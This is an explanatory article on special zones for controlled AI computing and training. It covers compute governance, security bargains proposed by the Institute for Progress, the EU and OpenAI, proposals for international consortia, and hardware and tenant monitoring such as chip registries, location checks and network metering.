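# Special economic zones for controlled AI computing and training

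## What a special zone for AI computing is

A special zone for AI computing, or compute zone, is a bounded site or area where AI computing runs under its own rules. Several governments and research institutes have proposed such zones in the 2020s, and a few states have started to build them. In the usual bargain, companies get something scarce, such as electricity, a fast permit or access to advanced chips, and in return accept security requirements, monitoring or limits on who may use the machines. Compute zones combine the special economic zone, an old instrument of trade policy, with the much newer idea that a government can influence AI by controlling the hardware. No state has yet run a zone for controlled training of the most advanced models for long, so evidence on whether such a zone can work, particularly where law, politics, the economy or physical safety is unstable, comes largely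 from neighbouring fields.

### Special economic zones

A special economic zone is a bounded area where a state applies different tax, customs, permitting or legal rules from the rest of its territory, through an administration specific to the zone. Writers on zones agree about the boundary and the rules but not about the administration. UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter in the UN trade and development body's 2019 investment report, lists infrastructure support instead. PEDL, a research programme on private firms in poorer countries, follows an older World Bank Group definition that includes "a single management or administration". Administration is the more useful criterion for computing, because somebody has to count the chips and decide who may enter.

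UNCTAD's definition excludes common industrial parks, which have a perimeter and sometimes publicly funded infrastructure, but where ordinary law applies. A large data centre under ordinary national law is likewise not a zone, even if it is fenced off. A compute zone need not be a special economic zone in the strict sense, since its unusual rules may come from a foreign government's export licence rather than the host country's law.

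For centuries, merchants stored and exchanged goods at free ports along trade routes, such as Gibraltar, Hamburg and Singapore, according to *Special Economic Zones*, a World Bank volume (Farole and Akinci, 2011). Ireland opened the first modern industrial free zone in 1959 beside Shannon airport, a refuelling stop that longer-range aircraft would soon not need. From the 1970s, governments in East Asia and Latin America used zones to attract foreign factories. China founded its zone at Shenzhen in 1980, and tested policies on foreign investment, land, labour and prices in its large zones before extending them to the rest of the country. Some later zones have their own courts, such as Dubai's international financial centre, where judges hear commercial cases in English. The number of zones worldwide has grown from 79 in 1975 to over 6,000 now, according to *Special Economic Zones and How to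 Tax Them*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers, 2026).

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. For frontier models, it comes from AI chips, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines as high-end, data-centre-grade chips for AI work. Many of these are graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens. A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast networking so that they work as a single system.

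Training is the phase in which a model learns from data. Chips run enormous numbers of examples through the model and slightly adjust its internal numbers, called model weights, each time. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions from people or programs. One inference takes far less computing than a training run, but a popular service runs inferences constantly.

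AI computing uses a lot of electricity, and the amount has grown fast. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 GPUs that drew about 30 megawatts (MW). That figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that in 2025 proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest then under construction would use 20 times as much.

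A developer can put a training cluster far from its users because no user is waiting for it to respond. The chips sit close together because they constantly exchange results, but the cluster needs little from outside except power, cooling, and a connection that carries data in and weights out. Getting power quickly matters much more than getting it cheaply, according to IFP's cost figures. A data centre built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, while electricity came to 5 per cent of that annual figure, roughly $560 a year. An idle chip therefore wastes about twenty times what its power would have cost. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how some operators build their own supply, partly or wholly off the grid, instead of waiting for a grid connection.

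Location matters more for inference than for training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes fleets of smaller sites, typically 10 to 30 MW each, in and around cities. But *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) argues that some inference tasks can tolerate the delay of running far away, so a remote zone could handle some inference too.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) maps new AI sites and finds tight clusters in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific, which together hold over 90 per cent of the leading firms' projected capacity. It attributes this pattern to a combination of energy, institutions and network connections, so available power alone does not guarantee that developers will come. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that developers can divide a training run among separate machines,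 so the run does not have to stay in one place. This is easier with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because the machines exchange updates less often. Any zone whose controls assume that the whole run happens within its borders has to account for this.

### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that a government could use control over AI chips to see who is developing powerful systems, steer computing capacity towards some projects and away from others, and enforce its rules by withholding capacity. Chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and skilled people are hard to measure and have civil liberties. Chips are physical, and large clusters of them are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of power.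 Whoever holds a chip can cut off another user, if necessary by disconnecting it. An inspector can count chips and add up their speed. Very few companies make them, and at the time one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, produced most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could supply.

For most industries, rules on the sale and use of products are enough. The paper gives three reasons to regulate the development of AI as well. A single copy of a trained model runs on fairly little hardware, so its users are hard to find. Thieves can take a model even if its owner never published it. Some harms, such as those from a pathogen design, also spread well beyond the place where the model is used.

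Governing AI through computing power has weaknesses. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some dangerous specialised models need little. Monitoring threatens privacy, and control over chips can concentrate power.

Later work has added a difficulty that was less visible in early 2024, which is that a model can now gain capability from extra computing during use, through repeated attempts or longer reasoning. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that a smaller model can, within limits, make up for less training this way. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports growing agreement that thresholds for training compute remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the technical traces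 monitors use to distinguish training from inference may grow more alike.

It is unclear how much of the world's AI computing already goes to inference. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, quotes the agency's 2026 report as finding that energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference", whereas *From Barrier to Bridge* still puts inference in the minority. The IEA asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, and nobody can settle the question until they do. Either way, a zone that regulates only training does not cover a growing share of the relevant work.

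### What "controlled" can mean

Controlled training is training that is allowed only if an outside authority can check who does it, on what chips and within what limits. "Controlled" covers three aims that people often treat as one.

One aim of a special zone is to protect models from theft, which IFP puts first. Training a powerful model takes huge amounts of capital and energy, but a thief could use the stolen weights with a modest investment. IFP also argues that companies underinvest in defence against state-backed hackers, because any firm that slows down to improve security may fall behind its rivals. It proposes that the government help companies with energy and permits in exchange for security commitments.

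Another aim is to keep chips from barred users. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and it revised the rules a year later. Guarding the hardware is not enough, because most AI developers rent chips and use them over a network, and a barred company that can rent chips does not need to smuggle them. Zone operators therefore also have to know who their customers are.

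The last aim is to limit what anyone trains, friendly or not. US law came closest to this with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations but did not limit the size of those runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger measures, including physical limits on how many chips can work together and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky run begins.

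A site can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. Soldiers and a sealed network can protect the weights while the tenant trains whatever it likes, and strict customer screening will not stop a hacker from stealing the trained model. The aims can also conflict. A limit on training works only if outsiders can inspect the site, but Sastry and colleagues warned that the information companies give regulators may itself attract spies.

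### Four actors and one training job

The host state is the state that contains the zone. The supplier state is the state whose export law governs the chips, currently mainly the United States. The operator runs the data centre, and the tenant is the company or government that uses the operator's chips, on site or remotely. In IFP's proposal, the United States is both host and supplier. If the zone is outside the supplier state, the operator has to satisfy two governments, whose interests may differ.

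Suppose a tenant wants to train a large model on 50,000 chips in such a foreign zone. The operator orders the chips, and the supplier state can refuse an export licence or set conditions on their destination, number and end users. When the chips arrive, customs officers and the zone's administration can check their serial numbers against the licence and record them in a register, so that inspectors can later tell whether any are missing.

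The administration can also set rules at installation, by capping the power supply or restricting the networking that joins separate machines into one cluster. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a standard eight-chip H100 machine at 10.2 kilowatts, so 50,000 H100 chips draw about 64 megawatts before cooling.

The operator next decides whether to admit the tenant. It can check who owns the company, who pays, and which country its engineers will log in from, and it can forbid the tenant from renting the capacity to anyone else. The tenant then uploads its code and data, and the host state may apply privacy or data-transfer rules to them.

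Before the run starts, an authority can require notice of its size. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the tenant keeps 40 per cent of that capacity busy for 60 days, the total is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations,

just over the threshold in the 2023 order. Two 30-day jobs under different company names would each fall below it, so a rule of this kind has to add related jobs together. While the chips run, monitors can compare the declared job with its power use and other technical traces. The tenant also saves copies of the half-finished weights in case of a breakdown, and near the end of the run each copy is worth almost as much to a thief as the final model.

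When training ends, the authority can require safety tests before the weights are moved. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 27 minutes. The rules might allow transfer only over an encrypted link to a named destination, or they might require the weights to stay in the zone and let the tenant serve its customers from there. The operator then has to delete leftover copies and, some years later, account for the sale or destruction of the chips.

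The supplier state has the most leverage before it delivers the hardware. After that, the host state controls the site, the operator controls whether the hardware runs, and the supplier's main threat is to withhold the next shipment. Once model weights have left the zone, controlling its hardware does little to control how they are used.

### Two hypotheses

Some argue that a zone can make up for weak conditions in the country around it. UNCTAD notes that where governance is weak and nationwide reform is difficult, officials often see zones as the only feasible option, or as a first step. Their belief doesn't establish that zones work in these conditions. The idea is somewhat more plausible for computing, because a data centre needs fewer workers than a factory district and few local suppliers. It can also generate its own electricity, its most valuable equipment comes from abroad, and contracts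 can specify that foreign law applies.

Others argue that a zone works only where the national economy and institutions are already sound. Farole and Akinci, whose book draws on case studies from several continents, write that the success of zones is "almost fully entwined" with the competitiveness of the national economy. Aliu and colleagues cite recent IMF findings that zones are effective where fiscal discipline and institutions are generally good. A computing campus also depends on the supplier state's continued trust in the host, on network cables that cross other countries' territory, and on a government that will not cancel the zone after an election. Its costly chips are concentrated in a few buildings, which makes them an easy target in a war.

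If zones can make up for poor conditions around them, a well-run zone in a badly governed or insecure country should do about as well as a similar zone elsewhere. If they depend on those conditions, they should do worse as the conditions worsen. The answer may vary with the type of weakness, since a zone authority can issue permits faster than a ministry but cannot provide air defence. It will also depend on how success is defined. Research on ordinary zones measures investment, exports and jobs, which helps in judging whether a compute zone would attract tenants but hardly helps in judging whether it would stop model weights from leaving or barred users from gaining access.

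## Policy proposals: what a zone would offer and demand

The most detailed designs for compute zones come from the United States and the European Union, where companies lack electricity and permits but have working courts and air defence. The designers assume that the host can guard a site and keep its promises. What they think a government should demand in return for speed ranges from protection against foreign spies to nothing. Other writers worry about the danger of the training itself and want several states to confine it to one supervised site.

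### Land, permits and loans

IFP wants the US federal government to choose regions where companies can quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW, about 50 times the size of the largest in early 2025. Together the zones would eventually hold tens or hundreds of gigawatts. They would go where building is easiest: federal land over which local authorities have little control, nuclear sites, coal plants close to retirement, and areas with good prospects for geothermal power. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the same institute argues for concentrating on a few regions because fewer parties would have to agree and companies could share the cost of power lines.

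The bottleneck is round-the-clock power. A new American transmission line takes ten years on average, and builders now add about 500 miles a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. In *Compute in America*, Datta (2025) blames lawsuits for much of the delay, because agencies prolong their reviews to make sure permits will survive in court. The Cardinal Hickory line entered its regulatory process in 2014 and got its first approvals in 2019 and 2020, but litigation delayed completion until 2024.

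Under the plan, an "AI data center czar" in the executive branch would list suitable federal land and old power plants, and coordinate the agencies involved. Owners intend to close 74 coal plants with a combined capacity of 35 GW by the end of 2029. These plants already have grid connections, and an Energy Department loan programme can pay for their conversion. The czar would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence and can move a zone's orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear to the front of the manufacturer's queue. The largest turbine maker, GE Vernova, has reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so this priority would help a zone. It would not increase the supply of turbines, however, so other buyers would wait longer.

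The Energy Department also lends money for new kinds of power plant, but it cannot pay out until the environmental review is complete. By then, the developer of a small nuclear reactor may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on design, siting and licensing. IFP would exempt from the review any steps that don't disturb the environment, such as design work and buying materials. It would also pay the loan in instalments as the project reaches its milestones.

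The boldest proposals rely on the government's legal powers. It could invoke emergency procedures for environmental review, classify parts of the review, or have the defence secretary exempt a project from the law on endangered species. The Defense Production Act also allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which IFP thinks might let agencies waive environmental review altogether and override state and local zoning. IFP concedes that projects under the Act have gone through environmental review until now, and its argument relies on how courts have read similar clauses in other statutes. It also notes that the first Trump administration lost many lawsuits because it rushed the repeal of rules. Relying on contested waivers could expose a zone to the litigation it was meant to avoid.

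### The security commitments

In return, the companies that build, operate and use the clusters would have to protect their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most capable attackers. IFP starts from existing federal standards. Companies would have to reach Level 3 of the Defense Department's cybersecurity programme for contractors, which certifies protection against state-sponsored hackers. Their networks would have to follow the strictest version of "zero trust", under which each person or program gets access only to what a given task requires and automated systems watch for unusual activity. IFP also includes standards for cloud services, software development, sensitive documents and the hardware that processes protected data.

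IFP admits that these standards were not written for AI data centres and leave gaps, so the government would contribute work of its own. Intelligence agencies would screen employees, track equipment shipments, inspect devices before they enter the building, and advise operators on how spies might steal weights or sabotage a site. A team from the defence and intelligence services would attack the data centres to find their weaknesses. National laboratories would study how to encrypt computation across a whole cluster and how to make chips resist physical tampering.

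In its submission to the federal consultation on an AI action plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) also proposes a pilot cluster that the Defense Department would build and run itself. The cluster would aim for Security Level 4 (SL-4) on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. A site at that level can withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. According to the submission, no AI training data centre had reached SL-4 by March 2025, though one probably could within a few years. Existing government data centres for classified work are no substitute, because their designers did not have to connect huge numbers of chips at full speed.

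These commitments serve only one of the three aims of control, protection against theft. They don't limit what a tenant trains or which customers may rent the chips. An American company on American soil raises fewer worries about barred users than a foreign operator does, but a government copying the design in the Gulf or South-East Asia would have to write the customer rules itself.

### The market-failure argument

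IFP justifies the bargain by a market failure, and its argument comes down to four claims.

1. When a hostile state steals a powerful model, the public suffers harm that the developer does not pay for.
2. Developers spend too little on keeping such a state out.
3. They spend too little because a company that spends more on its own falls behind its rivals.
4. Faster power and permits are worth more to a company than the extra security costs it.

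The claim about public harm is sound, but only for models whose weights should stay secret. A thief of such weights gains far more than it spends, and misuse can harm people who are not the developer's customers. The Institute for Progress supports freely published American models, except those with capabilities that strongly favour attackers in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to protect them from theft. The security duty should therefore depend on the model, but these zones tie it to the site.

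IFP bases its claim of underspending on a 2024 RAND report, which found that protection against sophisticated attackers would require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". This finding and the absence of any SL-4 data centre are good evidence that there was a gap in early 2025, but they don't show what caused it.

The claim about rivalry is the weakest of the four. IFP itself names cost and expertise as the main problems, and says that private companies generally cannot match the most sophisticated attackers without help from the intelligence services. A faster permit does not make a company secure if it lacks the experts, so the offer of government staff and testing may matter more than the permits. If rivalry were the whole cause, a law requiring the same security from every large developer would remove the disadvantage without any reward, and the case for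 a reward would have to rest on foreign competition. Gulf states offer cheap fuel and sovereign wealth, and a company that faces costs without benefits at home might build there.

IFP's proposal to attach security conditions to federal help has precedents. Recipients of smart-grid grants in 2009 had to adopt cybersecurity plans, and the Commerce Department can reclaim semiconductor subsidies from companies that break their terms. Both cases involve money, but a permit is harder to take back once the power plant is running, and the government would hesitate to shut down a cluster it considers vital to defence. Loans paid in instalments, or electricity that the authority releases in stages, would give the government leverage over the company for longer.

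### What a month of delay costs

Whether speed is worth more than security costs is partly a matter of arithmetic. Spread over four years, IFP's $45,000 of capital per H100 chip comes to about $940 a month. For electricity, the institute takes the chip's peak draw of 700 watts, 80 per cent utilisation, 25 per cent extra for cooling and other overheads, and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552 a year,

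or $46 a month, about a twentieth of the capital cost.

The ratio also seems to hold for the H100's successors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Spread over four years, that is $12.5 billion to $15 billion a year. A gigawatt running at 80 per cent uses about $630 million of electricity a year at IFP's price, so the ratio is between 20 and 24. A 5 GW cluster would cost at least $250 billion at these prices, and each idle month would waste more than $5 billion. Some of the money buys buildings that outlast the chips, so the four-year assumption slightly overstates the yearly cost.

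Each month saved is worth one forty-eighth of the capital, or about 2 per cent. If a zone brings a cluster into use six months earlier, the operator could spend up to 12.5 per cent of its capital on security ($5,625 per H100) and still break even. Some security measures also slow the chips down. Losing 5 per cent of the cluster's output would cost about $560 per chip a year, as much as the electricity, but saving two and a half months would more than make up for that loss over four years.

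The calculation fits a finished building full of chips that is waiting for a grid connection. A company still waiting for a permit has usually not bought the chips yet, or can install them elsewhere, and because Nvidia brings out better chips every year, a late buyer gets more for its money. Such a company loses sales and falls behind competitors, and the $45,000 figure does not show whether those losses are larger or smaller than the cost of idle capital. The operator also benefits from speed only once, at the start, but pays for guards, vetting and slower chips every year, so once it has its power, it has a reason to economise on all three.

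### A European version

The European plan keeps the fast permits but ties security requirements to the work done in a zone instead of making them a condition of entry. *AI data centres in Europe*, a 2025 submission to the European Commission by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an EU regulation that would require most member states to designate at least one Special Compute Zone. Richer, larger or less crowded countries might have to designate more or bigger zones, under a formula based on economic output, population density and land area. Very small states could meet lighter requirements or take part voluntarily. The proposal is meant to address a shortage of capacity. In data that cover roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute, the EU hosts about 5 per cent and the United States nearly 75 per cent.

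Each zone would start with 200 MW, one twenty-fifth of IFP's minimum, and grow to between 500 and 1,000 MW by 2030. The regulation would harmonise the permit procedure in particular. A developer would use one digital portal to apply for land use, environmental approval, grid connection and construction, and the authorities would have to decide within 180 days. If they missed the deadline, the developer could build. Officials would settle questions of general public interest when they designated the zone. After that, they would check each project only against published conditions, which could include noise limits at the boundary and standards for water use. A hub within EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, would help states find sites.

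The Centre for Future Generations gives the present wait as over 24 months in one place and over 48 in another, so the time saved is uncertain but would be large in either case. It cites Spain as evidence that deadlines work. A 2022 decree there simplified environmental approval for solar farms and, by one estimate, halved the time for permits. A solar farm on land of low ecological value is easier to approve than a data centre that needs hundreds of megawatts and a water supply. Data centres with permits would also still need a source of power. Under the same plan, operators would generate some of their own and use gas in the near term.

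The security model has three tiers, which the submission matches to RAND's levels.

| Tier | Intended work | Added safeguards | Attackers it should stop | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Most commercial AI | Encrypted weights, staff training | Opportunists with little skill | SL1–SL2 |
| B | Sensitive work, including training of large general-purpose models | Anomaly detection, penetration tests, zero trust | Criminal groups, insiders | SL2–SL3 |
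| C | Defence, elections, core public services | Hardware protection, upload limits, vetting by intelligence agencies | State hackers and intelligence services | SL3–SL4 |

An upload limit restricts how fast data can leave the building. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take over 18 days, which gives guards time to notice.

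The training of large models falls into Tier B, whose safeguards should stop criminals and insiders. IFP wants to protect this training from Chinese state hackers, the attackers that worry the Americans most. A European zone could therefore comply fully with its own rules and still lose its model weights to them. The Commission could correct this by adding frontier training to its list of critical uses, which it would update regularly with the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Special Compute Zones*, a later set of answers from the Centre for Future Generations, defends the tiers because costs rise substantially at each step. It says that a small state could offer Tier A alone and leave critical work to richer members. That is sensible for hospitals and ministries, but it means that a developer choosing a site may find very different protection in neighbouring zones under the same regulation.

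The Centre for Future Generations also addresses barred users, whom IFP's zone proposal does not cover. It suggests that the EU invest with the United States in chips whose approximate location can be verified, and offer this in exchange for dependable supplies. The EU could then use the zone as a bargaining point with the United States.

Parts of the plan are now in a bill. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would require member states deploying data centre capacity to designate "data centre acceleration zones", with a single information point and easier permits. The Commission could also grant strategic project status to data centres that are notably innovative or sustainable, or that spread capacity more evenly across the Union. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, protection would depend on the customer, since public bodies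 would have to buy cloud services at one of four assurance levels, based on the risk, wherever the servers are. EUDCA, the European data centre association, welcomed the zones, and the law firm Arthur Cox expects that a developer's plans for reusing waste heat will influence where it can build. Parliament and the member states' governments decide on the bill jointly, according to the European Parliament's file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In mid-June 2026 the governments were still preparing their first position, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

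### OpenAI's economic zones

OpenAI, which stands to gain most directly from faster permits, has proposed zones with no security condition. Its November 2024 blueprint suggested "AI Economic Zones", which states and the federal government would create together to speed up approvals for data centres, solar and wind farms, and idle nuclear reactors (OpenAI, 2024). States that subsidise a project could ask for a share of its computing capacity for their public universities. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (OpenAI, 2025) added tax incentives, training for local workers, and waivers from environmental review on grounds of national security, but no duty to protect the models.

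OpenAI mentions safeguards for data centres abroad, for example in a possible partnership with Gulf states. The Logic's *OpenAI calls for new AI zones and rules to ensure U.S. advantage* reports that the company's January 2025 blueprint envisaged shared security rules for a network of partner countries. In the US, OpenAI leaves safeguards to the companies. *Star-Spangled AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the January proposals call for hardly any safety or security requirements, though the group likes the idea of properly targeted zones. IFP argues that a company protects a model only up to its value to the company, while a theft may harm others much more. That argument addresses a reply OpenAI could make, that it already has every reason to guard its own models.

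OpenAI offers local benefits on loose terms. Goetzel describes the exchange in a blog for Harvard's Kennedy School. The company gets permits, fast approvals and financial incentives. The local government gets construction work, tax revenue and a famous partner, but bears the strain on the grid and the political risk of a hurried review. Universities get an unspecified amount of computing time. Goetzel warns them not to mistake it for real investment, since it loses value as technology companies give away more of it.

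### Tax breaks, residents and the companies that stay outside

The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* rejects state-level zones altogether. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that zones give companies large tax breaks, that residents cannot hold anyone to account, and that the benefits rarely reach them. The argument is one paragraph long and is supported by a resource on American tax-incentive zones rather than data centres.

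Figures on data centres partly support this. A 2017 US Chamber of Commerce estimate, which Goetzel reproduces, is that a typical large data centre provides 1,688 local jobs during construction and 157 afterwards, while state and local taxes fall from $9.9 million to $1.1 million a year. AI sites have since become much larger, so the ratio is more useful than the totals. A 2024 Virginia legislative study found significant local tax revenue and a meaningful number of jobs, with the jobs tapering off after construction, according to ProMarket. Tax revenue is therefore a locality's main long-term benefit from a data centre, and a zone that waives the tax gives up most of that benefit.

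IFP has a partial answer, because its zones rely on permits and loans and do not need local tax breaks. It is more open to criticism than OpenAI on accountability, because it recommends classifying parts of the environmental review and says openly that secrecy would limit opponents' ability to sue. Secrecy may be justified for the floor plan of a building that foreign spies want to enter, but it is harder to justify for water use and air pollution, because residents cannot challenge effects that are kept from them. The Centre for Future Generations would require operators to publish their water use, hourly emissions and plans for waste heat, which partly addresses the complaint. But it would also let construction start when an overworked office has failed to reply. OpenAI has suggested local trusts, modelled on Alaska's oil fund, that would pay residents a share of a project's profits. So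 far this is only an idea for discussion, but a state could make it a condition of entry.

The other weakness is that the companies with the best alternatives to a zone are likely to be the richest developers, whose models most need protection. The Centre for Future Generations notes that xAI reportedly got its Colossus data centre running in about four months, partly because it bought an abandoned factory that already had most of its permits. A company that can do this gains little from a zone and avoids its security rules by staying out. IFP relies on easier and faster access to energy to attract companies. That is a strong incentive for one enormous site, but a weaker one if developers spread a training run over several smaller sites.

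IFP also argued that American export controls would make companies hesitate to build abroad, citing a January 2025 rule that capped the number of chips for many foreign data centres. The US government abandoned that rule within months. If a zone attracts companies only because rules elsewhere are strict, it loses its appeal when those rules are dropped, and this can happen even in a country as stable as the United States. A government could avoid this problem by requiring the same security of every large training site and using the zone only to help companies build faster. The security would then come from a general law, and the zone would just make that law easier for companies to accept.

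### One supervised site for several states

Some proposals would ban certain AI work outside the zone. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, described an "island" in a *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Researchers who wanted to build AI beyond human ability would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Governments would make such work illegal everywhere else. A system could leave the island for commercial use only once it was provably safe.

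*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an October 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an institution based on a similar idea. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Member states would jointly support a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks, and the members would share the benefits of the consortium's work. The paper expressly leaves aside whether states would agree to a moratorium and what laws would enforce it.

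A company that fails to get into one of IFP's zones can build more slowly elsewhere, but a project that a consortium rejects cannot go ahead if the consortium runs the only legal site. Whoever controls the consortium's governing body therefore decides which research happens, so the voting rules are the most important part of the design. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, takes as its model the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members invested in a shared system and voted in proportion to their shares, of which the United States at first held about 61 per cent. Weighted votes make it easier for a leading power to join, but they give the other members less reason to trust the result.

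Milder proposals would leave training outside the zone legal. In two reports from 2024 and 2025, the Centre for Future Generations proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. It would give Europe a public institution for advanced AI as an alternative to existing developers. Under its 2026 bill, the European Commission would recognise "frontier AI priority projects" and support the allocation of computing resources to them. A public authority would select these projects too, but rejected applicants could still rent chips on the market. Both proposals would subsidise selected projects without restricting dangerous training by others.

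The weights are a harder problem for a shared site than for a national one. In IFP's zones, the company owns them and the government helps to guard them. A consortium would have to hold them itself and let members use the model over a network. Members who feared that the host would cut them off might insist on their own copies, but each copy is another target for thieves and would let its owner continue training the model at home. If there were only one copy, the host state could seize the whole project after a coup or a change of government. Members could split the decryption key so that no single member could unlock the stored weights. The host could still switch off the power, and weights in use on a running machine need a different kind of protection.

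Critics object that such monopolies concentrate power. A body that alone possesses the most capable AI might dominate its own members, and if its safety methods were wrong, no independent laboratory could show it. Defenders can answer that a few companies already hold much of this power without any treaty, and that competition pushes them to take risks. This answer is strongest if the consortium's members can overrule its managers in practice, which is uncertain when only the managers understand the technology.

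The incentive to stay outside also grows as more states join. If every other state stops training, a lone defector can take the lead with a modest cluster. The state furthest ahead, whose consent matters most, gives up the most by joining. If the chip-making countries belong to the consortium, members could withhold chips from states that refuse, but chips already delivered would keep working. A fixed limit on training also becomes less restrictive each year as algorithms improve.

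Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI work, propose limits on training without a joint project. Their *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training for all and track AI chips to enforce the limit. No one would gain exclusive control of a superior model because no one would train one. Members would forgo the benefits that the consortium was supposed to share, and each would still have to be sure that the others had no hidden cluster.

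## Technical analyses of entry control and monitoring

Whether a zone belongs to one government or to a consortium, someone has to check what happens inside its data centres. Engineers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested only some on real equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, rates twenty controls from published studies as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no new science), in need of research, or speculative. It rates most administrative controls, such as inspection, as deployable now, but finds that most devices that would remove an authority's need to trust the operator still need research.

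### Chips, staff and deliveries

A chip registry records each advanced chip's owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard, so that inspectors can spot missing or undeclared chips. The review rates registries as near-term. Tracking is easier because few factories make these chips; fewer than two dozen could make sufficiently advanced ones in 2023. A registry doesn't slow the chips down, but the authority has to trust whoever enters the data. The authority also learns how much computing capacity each company owns, which is sensitive, though much less so than the company's models or code.

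Between inspections, location checks can show whether a chip has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key held in the hardware, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Proving that it is within 30 kilometres requires a reply within 0.2 milliseconds, so a zone would need a timing server on or beside the site. A study cited in the review estimates, from a design rather than a working network, that several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The review describes the software version as near-term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the result is only as reliable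 as the chip's protection of its key, so the authority also has to trust the chip's maker. The checks would show a supplier state that its chips were still in the zone, but not who was using them.

Guards, locks and cameras are already standard in data centres, and they detect intruders and the removal of equipment. Staff vetting, which is meant to catch insider threats, is also ready for use, but it intrudes on employees' private lives, slows hiring and depends on the agency that does it. In a foreign zone, that agency usually belongs to the host state, and the supplier state may have little access to recruits' records.

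Checks at the gate also have to cover deliveries. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) consulted 21 experts, warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the building with its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms for undeclared machines. This would be easy to arrange in a new zone, but an existing data centre would need a disruptive survey.

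### Tenants and the network edge

Before giving a tenant access, the operator can check who the tenant is and who ultimately owns it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that companies renting out computing already collect customers' names, payment details, tax identifiers and login locations. Customers can falsify much of this, so detecting a determined front company requires further checks. Banks apply "enhanced due diligence" to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the beneficial owner, the person or company that really controls the account. Only a few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a zone could afford these checks for every large tenant.

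Identity checks don't slow computing, but they expose the tenant's owners and staff to scrutiny, and privacy law may restrict what an operator can pass to a foreign government. They also rely on an operator that earns money from the tenant it is checking. The review rates them as near-term rather than deployable because providers would have to share information, since each provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing.

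The operator can measure how much data enters and leaves at the network edge without reading any of it. Many providers already meter this traffic for billing. Little data needs to enter or leave during a large training run, so heavy outgoing traffic is a reason to investigate.

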